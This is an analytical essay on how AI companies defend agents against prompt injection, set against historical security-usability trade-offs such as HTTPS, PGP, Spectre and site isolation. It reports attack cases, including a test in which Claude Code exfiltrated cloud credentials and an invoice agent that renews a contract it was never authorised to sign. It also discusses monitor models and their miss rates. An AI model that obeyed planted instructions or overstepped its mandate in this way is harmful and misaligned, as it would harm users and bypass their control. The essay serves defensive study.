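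In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Hiding untrusted data from the planner wouldn't have helped, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

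In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents automatically on a software repository, for example to sort bug reports. The agent runs in a sandbox, a container behind a firewall, and never holds a password or access key. Separate components keep the keys and make the agent's requests to outside services.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) calls keeping secrets from the agent a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding requires broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository. Reinstalling these in the agent's container would have duplicated setup work and required more openings in the firewall. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones, so the agent keeps its tools but can't see what those folders contain.

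These sandboxes protect the computer better than they protect the user's accounts. Anthropic notes that Cowork limits what Claude can reach only until the user adds connectors to other services. An agent in a perfect sandbox could still email an invoice to a stranger if it had a connector for sending mail.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes features instead of confining them. OpenAI offered it from 13 February to customers on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Personal and self-serve business accounts began to get it on 4 June. It is optional, and people who switch it on for their own account can switch it off for a single chat.

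The help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images in replies | May not appear, and ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web. Uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research (long reports from many sources) | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access, even with the user's approval |
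| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though ChatGPT can still use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, personal and self-serve accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections. Finance and shopping-agent features are off |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators choose the apps and actions |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

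Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving, not to stop injections. A planted instruction in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI says it turned some features off completely because it couldn't offer strong deterministic guarantees for them. That is evidence about what OpenAI could secure in early 2026, but it doesn't rule out a design that keeps agent mode working safely.

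Administrators get more control over apps because some companies rely on apps for essential work. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. Emailing an invoice outside the company seems to fall under that advice, so a cautious administrator would block Dana's honest request along with the forged one.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Adding a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside it.

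This is good evidence that isolation can make a product more convenient. It supports PRUDENTIA's argument that a fair comparison has to count the interruptions an agent would otherwise cause. However, Anthropic doesn't report how often the network block stopped useful work, so the 84% measures only the gain in convenience.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will last, because longer commands and teams of agents make it harder to notice when something goes wrong. Its auto mode, in which a model screens actions, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic therefore recommends running auto mode inside a sandbox rather than using it to replace one.

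Google uses both fixed rules and models to decide when its browser agent should ask the user for confirmation. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent must get confirmation before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before purchases, payments and messages, it "will try to pause" and ask. The list applies regardless of what a web page contains, but recognising these actions partly depends on a model.

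OpenAI's Safe Url check is narrower, looking only for cases where the agent would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. It covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in deep research. The check should interrupt people far less than asking before every visit. But OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking data through a web address, and does not promise that the page's content is trustworthy.

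OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies building their own agents require approval whenever an agent would go beyond its assigned task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. A payment rule that checked only the recipient and the amount would let the renewal through.

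### Separating reading from acting

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple way to decide when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule extends Willison's trifecta, because C includes changes such as deleting files as well as sending data out. Paying a bill from an emailed invoice involves all three, so it would need approval.

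Meta published the rule in October 2025 as guidance. It didn't name a product that follows the rule, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a travel assistant reads both the web and the user's private details, so it asks the user before every booking. In another, a research assistant can browse freely, but its browser has none of the user's logins. In a third, a coding agent can change a company's production systems, but it reads only material from trusted authors.

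A developer can satisfy the rule by narrowing a property without removing it. Meta's example email assistant may read strangers' messages and the user's whole inbox, and send mail to trusted recipients without approval. Planted text could still make it send a private message to the wrong trusted recipient. An agent may also switch to a different pair of properties partway through a task, for instance by browsing the web first and then opening internal systems with all communication switched off. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

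Chrome uses one model to plan actions and another to approve them. The planner reads web pages directly, whereas CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from its planner. The second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of each proposed action and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. Parker names the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, and Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

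This arrangement lets the agent change its plan after reading a page, which CaMeL's planner can't do. But it gives up CaMeL's guarantee, because the critic is a model and can be wrong. The critic should flag an agent that opens the user's bank while shopping for a T-shirt. It may be less likely to flag an agent that a misleading review has steered to the wrong shirt, since buying a shirt fits the request.

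Google also limits which websites the agent may use for each task. In the full design, one list holds sites the agent may only read, and another holds sites where it may also click and type. An agent could collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at a shop, but couldn't touch the user's email. A component that never sees web content approves additions to the lists. The first version tracks only the sites where the agent may act. Parker says this is because the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the limits affect users' real tasks.

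GitHub lets an agent read the repository while it works, but holds the agent's proposed changes until it finishes. Software then checks whether the workflow's owner allowed that kind of change, enforces a limit such as three proposed code changes per run, and strips out secrets and unwanted links. Another job scans the changes for threats before GitHub applies them.

An agent that has read planted text may still propose bad code, but it can't flood a project with hundreds of proposals. However, because GitHub applies the changes after the agent has finished, the agent can't post a question and act on the answer in the same run.

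### Label tracking in products

GitHub also labels what agents read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that ranks each issue, comment and code change by its author's role in the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. The workflow's owner sets a minimum rank, and software removes anything ranked lower before the agent sees it.

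According to GitHub's documentation, the default minimum for public repositories is "approved", which mostly means content from owners, members and invited collaborators. Private repositories have no automatic filter, but everything in them would count as approved anyway.

The default would prevent an agent from sorting bug reports from the public. GitHub's example of an automated maintenance workflow lowers the minimum so the agent can see issues from outside contributors. A maintainer can instead keep the default and approve individual issues with a label or, if the owner has enabled it, a thumbs-up. This is endorsement in practice, and it requires someone to read each issue first.

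GitHub's filter is cruder than FIDES, which can hide a stranger's text from the planner and still have a quarantined model summarise it, while GitHub's agent gets nothing from a filtered issue. GitHub Next also labels data that came from private repositories but doesn't yet use the labels to block leaks.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026, in version 1.3.0 of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) marks it as experimental, and developers have to switch it on. FIDES then hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default. Developers can turn hiding off and rely on policy checks alone, which makes the agent easier to debug.

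Microsoft's walkthrough turns hiding off for an agent that sorts bug reports, posts comments and fixes obvious typos. A planted instruction tells the agent to read a file of secrets and publish it as a comment. The agent can read the file, but the software then blocks the public comment because the agent's context contains private data. The policies also forbid writing to a file after reading untrusted text, so if a stranger reports a typo, the agent has to ask a person before fixing it.

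A second Microsoft project adds labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes this as an experiment that users enable with a hidden setting, and it covers only selected GitHub tools. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption, but one that has read both a stranger's issue and private code can't post publicly on its own. The labels are coarse, since the system treats everything in a private repository as trusted, including text copied from elsewhere.

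The same article shows how labels can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. In its example, an assistant that answers a user's email reads confidential sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. It then can't reply to Marco without approval. But because the label covers the whole reply, the assistant would also need approval to send Marco an answer that had nothing to do with sales.

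The strictest measures are mostly the ones that users or developers have to choose:

| Measure | Date of release or description | Status |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai container | Described May 2026 | Built in |
| Claude Cowork virtual machine | Described May 2026 | Built in, with the agent's loop now outside |
| Chrome's critic and site limits | Described December 2025 | Built in, with simpler site limits at first |
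| GitHub's read-only agents and delayed changes | Public preview, June 2026 | Default |
| GitHub's integrity filter | Public preview, June 2026 | Default on public repositories, adjustable |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | February 2026, personal accounts from June | Optional |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | May 2026 | Optional and experimental |
| Label tracking in Copilot CLI | 2026 | Optional and experimental |

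### Why adoption is partial

Adoption has not been especially slow. CaMeL and FIDES both date from 2025. Google had borrowed from CaMeL by December of that year, and Microsoft had released FIDES by May 2026. But companies mostly adopted parts of these designs or made them optional, and that needs explaining.

Lost usefulness is one reason, as the companies themselves say. OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as reducing risk "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features". It also warns businesses that controls which obstruct legitimate work can discourage adoption or push employees towards less supervised tools. Most benchmark results for CaMeL and FIDES also show lost usefulness. Figures from customers would be better evidence, but the companies' documents don't include them. They don't report, for example, how many repository owners lower GitHub's filter or how often people turn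 Lockdown Mode off for a chat.

Labelling also takes engineering effort. To connect a new tool server to FIDES, Microsoft's labelling software, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. In Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which leaves a security gap. Microsoft suggests that developers leave FIDES out of early prototypes if labelling would slow them down. Labels also work best when tools from different companies use the same format, and Microsoft is still seeking agreement on one.

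The evidence on demand for stronger security is mixed. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for a "small set of highly security-conscious users" and said most people didn't need it. That was the company's judgement rather than a measurement, and less than four months later it began offering the mode to personal accounts. Anthropic reports that businesses often ask how to secure the connections between agents and other services. Some also objected to Cowork's virtual machine because its stronger isolation prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside it, which was another of their security requirements.

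Companies may also consider label tracking less urgent because their models resist most attacks. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. Anthropic puts the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. It treats the second figure as a reason to keep sandboxes, but a sandbox takes much less work to maintain than labels for every tool.

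Competition is a plausible explanation but has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported two months later that the company considered prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A company might release a browser agent under those conditions because it was worried about rivals, or because it judged the benefits to be worth the risk. Anthropic gives the second reason for its own products, arguing that the downside of not deploying agents grows as they become more capable. It also held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage the model could do, so commercial pressure doesn't always determine whether a company releases a model.

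## Historical cases in which security did or did not stop costing usability

Companies might make strict isolation the default if it burdened their users less. Web encryption was once a burden and now goes almost unnoticed, while encrypted email is still awkward and some processor fixes still slow computers down. The reasons for the difference suggest which of isolation's drawbacks could shrink.

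### Web encryption

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web protocol HTTP, stops anyone on the network between a browser and a website from reading or altering a page. Around 2002, Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach found in *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers* that encryption cut the number of requests a server could handle by a factor of 3.4 to 9. Amazon encrypted only the last steps of a purchase, including payment, and left the connection unencrypted while customers chose their goods.

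The security researcher Steven Bellovin described a designer whose whole system would have cost ten times as much with HTTPS. In a discussion among network operators, Sam (2008) replied that their company had moved decryption to special hardware in front of its servers.

By 2010 HTTPS no longer added much load to servers, at least at Google, which made it the default for Gmail that January without adding any machines. ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), written by one of the Google engineers, puts encryption at less than 1% of the processor load on the servers that handled the connections. Faster processors probably account for most of the change, but the engineers also cut the memory each connection needed from about 50 kilobytes to 5.

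HTTPS didn't become universal even when it took little computation. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that 55% to 70% of page loads still used plain HTTP in 2015. The main obstacle by then was the certificate, a file from an organization that browsers trust, confirming that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for one. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install it, and had to repeat the work every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

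Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened in December 2015, issues free certificates automatically. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site's address by completing a small task, and installs the certificate. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal. By January 2019 the service had issued 538 million of them, and in May of that year it had 13 full-time staff.

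Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that 30% to 45% of Chrome's page loads used HTTPS in 2015, rising to 95% to 99% around 2020. Let's Encrypt doesn't account for all of the increase, because browsers also began labelling HTTP pages "Not Secure" during those years. But more than a third of the million most popular sites were using Let's Encrypt by 2019. The service launched almost six years after Gmail's switch, which suggests that lower computing costs alone weren't enough for widespread adoption.

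Let's Encrypt could automate its check because the check confirms only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is or whether they are honest. A phishing site can therefore get a certificate. Other issuers sold certificates that required a person to examine business documents. Aas and colleagues argue that dropping this step lost little, since research had found that users didn't notice or understand the difference.

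Stricter rules became tolerable only after most sites had switched to HTTPS. In October 2026, Chrome began asking every user for permission before making an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). In an earlier trial limited to public sites, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. The same rule would have interrupted people far more often in 2015. Thompson and colleagues left private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, out of the planned default because many networks reuse the same private address, so it has no single owner who could be issued a certificate.

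Security measures that have become easier to use can also become inconvenient again. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on one common type of issuer's key. Affected sites will need replacements, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Owners who renew certificates automatically should have little to do, but those who install them by hand will have to do so again.

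### SSH and memory-safe languages

Administrators used to control distant computers with telnet, which sent passwords across the network as readable text. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher in Helsinki, wrote SSH as an encrypted replacement in 1995 after an attacker collected passwords from his university's network. Users typed `ssh` instead of `telnet` and got the same command line. They could also set up a key and stop typing passwords, which made SSH more convenient than telnet.

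SSH does leave one decision to the user. When the user first connects to a computer, SSH shows a string of characters that identifies the computer's key and asks whether to continue. Comparing that string with a trusted copy takes effort, so most people presumably accept it without checking. SSH limits the risk by remembering the key and warning the user if it later changes.

In the language C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers can use such mistakes to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Java prevent this with checks and memory management while the program runs, which slows it down. Rust, whose first stable release was in 2015, does most of this checking when the programmer compiles the program, which shifts much of the burden from the computer to the programmer. Some checks, such as whether a position in a list exists, still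 happen at run time.

Rust's compiler rejects some programs that would have been safe, so programmers have to restructure them or mark a section as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. CaMeLoT makes a similar trade-off when it checks an agent's plan before running it. But a Rust program only has to pass the compiler once and may then run millions of times, whereas an agent usually writes a new plan for every request.

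### Email encryption and military labels

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP 5.0, a program whose interface many people considered good. Only a third succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. When Ruoti and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2015 with a newer tool, Mailvelope, one of 10 pairs of participants succeeded.

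The difficulty was in what people had to understand and do, so faster computers could not have helped. Each person had to create a pair of keys, give one to the other person and keep the second private. Herley (2016), in *More is Not the Answer*, recalls that in 1999 few people accepted that a product's interface, rather than its users, might be to blame.

Messaging apps later removed most of this work. WhatsApp finished switching its billion users to end-to-end encryption in 2016 without requiring them to do anything. The company controls the software at both ends and distributes the keys itself, which no single company can do for email. Users can compare codes to check that they have the right keys, but the app works even if they don't. Email was therefore hard to protect because people had to manage keys across many unconnected programs and providers, not because of encryption itself.

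Security made multilevel military systems harder to use, and nobody solved the problem through automation. Their designers wanted one computer to hold data at several levels of classification. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule, a program that has read secret data can't write to an unclassified file. An officer who opened a secret report could then be unable to send an unclassified note from the same session, even if the note had nothing to do with the report. Data tended to end up with higher classification labels over time, and lowering them usually required a person to review the material.

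People worked around the rule. Designers exempted "trusted" programs from it. Many organizations cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine and treated all its output as secret until someone reviewed it. Others kept a separate computer for each level and carried data between them by hand. Better hardware made these systems faster but couldn't determine whether a note revealed a secret. Label creep in agents is a version of the same problem.

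### Processor fixes after Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast internal memory. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that read secrets from those traces. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cites benchmarks in which Linux's default fixes slowed Intel systems by 7% to 16% and AMD systems by 3% to 4%.

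Part of this slowdown later disappeared. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured successive generations of processors and found that fixes built into the hardware had cut the slowdown tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system. For JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, the slowdown stayed roughly the same.

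*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) similarly describes Meltdown as manageable and Spectre as resistant to countermeasures. Manufacturers can prevent Meltdown by stopping the processor from briefly using data that the program has no permission to read. Spectre exploits the processor's guesses about what a program will do next, and processors owe much of their speed to this guessing.

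Full protection would also cause larger slowdowns than those measured. Randal finds that the most widely used fixes, even in combination, cover only a small share of the known variants. According to the abstract of *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, complete protection would slow systems unacceptably in realistic use, because it would require clearing several internal stores very often and leaving neighbouring processor cores idle.

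Spectre is an uncomfortable precedent for agents. The ability to change its plan after reading an email makes an agent both useful and vulnerable, so a fix that completely removes the vulnerability may also remove the benefit.

### Browser site isolation

Google's browser team dealt with Spectre by keeping each site's data in separate memory instead of stopping processors from guessing which instructions to run next. Chrome already ran web pages in restricted processes (running programs with separate memory), but pages from different sites could share one. A malicious page could load another site into its own process and use Spectre to read that site's data. Site isolation gives each process pages from only one site. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe in *Site Isolation* how Google turned it on for everyone using Chrome on a desktop or laptop.

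They compared equal-sized groups of Windows users over two weeks in October 2018, and also tested individual pages in the laboratory:

| Measure | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Page processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory per page process, median | 87 MB | 42 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
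| The same when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |
| Memory for the worst single page tested | – | 89% more |

Total memory across users rose by 9% to 13%, much less than the number of processes, because each process had less to do. Chrome starts a new process while it waits for the network, so most of the startup time adds no delay. That doesn't help when someone goes back to a page that Chrome has already stored, so those pages slowed down the most.

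Isolation also restored some features. Browsers had responded to Spectre by making their clocks less precise and disabling a memory-sharing feature, which disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD. Changes to how browsers ran JavaScript had slowed some work by up to 15%. Chrome reversed these measures wherever site isolation was on. Claude Code's sandbox similarly let Anthropic drop most approval prompts.

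The project took almost 450,000 lines of code, partly because websites legitimately use each other's material. A filter that relied only on the declared type of each file would have blocked 20% of the responses it examined. Reis and colleagues made the filter inspect the contents as well, which brought the figure below 1%. Pages can still load scripts and images from other sites, so isolation doesn't protect those files.

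Google limited this protection on phones, where memory is scarcer. In 2019, according to the Chromium Blog, Chrome for Android isolated only sites where people enter passwords, and only on devices with enough memory (2 gigabytes at the time). This raised memory use by 3% to 5%. Mozilla began work on its own version in April 2018, and The Hacker News (2021) reported that the rollout to Firefox users began three years later.

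### Whether security and usability trade off at all

Garfinkel (2004), in *Keep It Simple*, wrote that many IT professionals saw security and usability as opposing goals. Sasse, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths*, call that trade-off a myth and discuss where it came from. The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* criticize designers for putting better interfaces on the same security controls when they should reconsider the controls. The slides also quote Herley's complaint that security people value users' time at zero.

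*In Search of Usable Security* (Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, 2004) describes how experienced security researchers helped introduce certificates for a wireless network at their own laboratory. They expected to avoid the usual problems but ran into them. Their redesigned system made joining the network about a hundred times faster, and its users rated it highly. The extra time the old procedure took had not made users any safer.

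Some trade-offs remain even after redesign, however. *A Brief Introduction to Usable Security* (2008) describes replacing passwords with personal questions that the user can answer easily and strangers can't. The method generally worked, but people close to the user, especially a spouse, could answer many of the questions. Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023) write for developers who have to weigh usability against security, although Smith also co-wrote the article on trade-off myths. The two positions are compatible if most products waste so much effort that a better design can improve both security and usability, and developers have to choose between them only when a product is already well designed.

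Security prevents results the user doesn't want, and usability makes it easier to get the results they do want. The two conflict only when software can't tell whether the user wants the result of an action. Designers can often get that information from something the user does anyway. If an application can open only the files a user picks in the system's file window, picking a file both gives the command and grants the permission. The user does no extra work, and a malicious application can't read any other files. Designers call this security by designation.

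The method fails when the user's action doesn't specify the detail that matters for security. Someone who clicks a link in a phishing email chooses the link but not the address behind it. The software can't determine which site they meant to visit, so it has to rely on a warning, which the user may ignore.

### The same conditions applied to agents

Three conditions explain most of these outcomes. Security reduced usability less when software could provide the protection automatically, when the main burden was computation that later became cheaper, and when users' ordinary actions already showed what they wanted. Each condition suggests a prediction that researchers could test on agents.

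Isolation meets the first condition only in part. A sandbox needs no decisions from the user, and software can label an email as coming from outside the company about as mechanically as it can check who controls a web address. But somebody has to decide what an agent may do with that email, and models still make mistakes when they write such policies. If automation works as it did for certificates, companies will first adopt controls that suit every customer without adjustment. Products shipped by 2026 fit this pattern, since sandboxes are often built in while label tracking remains optional.

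The second condition holds for the extra tokens that isolation uses, which some estimates already put at only a few cents per task. It may also hold for planning mistakes, which stronger models tend to make less often, but not for a payment that a policy forbids. As with JavaScript after Spectre, the loss from forbidden actions should stay roughly constant from one model to the next. A test would need to run different models on the same tasks with the same policies, and count the tasks that a policy blocks separately from those that the model gets wrong.

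Whether a request shows the user's intent depends on its wording. "Forward these three emails to Priya" specifies the emails and the recipient, so software can derive the permission from the request. "Send the March invoice to the address in Dana's last email" specifies where to find the address, but the user hasn't seen the address. Most of AgentDyn's requests also leave the action or some of its details open. An interface could have the user select the address in Dana's email, which would work like the file window. But people use agents to avoid such steps, and each task they delegate leaves software with fewer user actions from which to infer their intent.

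The comparison with web encryption has a more basic problem. HTTPS keeps out changes made by strangers on the network, which almost no reader wants. But an agent's user may want a stranger's text to change what the agent does, such as when the task is to pay an invoice or fix a reported bug. Encryption can deliver an email intact, but it can't determine whether the agent should follow the instructions in it.

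Site isolation is a closer parallel, because websites do need to influence each other. A shop's page may contain another company's payment form, and the two must communicate. Chrome kept the small set of interactions that web standards already allowed, and each page's programmers decide in advance how it responds to a message. FIDES's constrained queries are similar. They can handle a meeting request but are much less suited to a colleague's open-ended to-do list.
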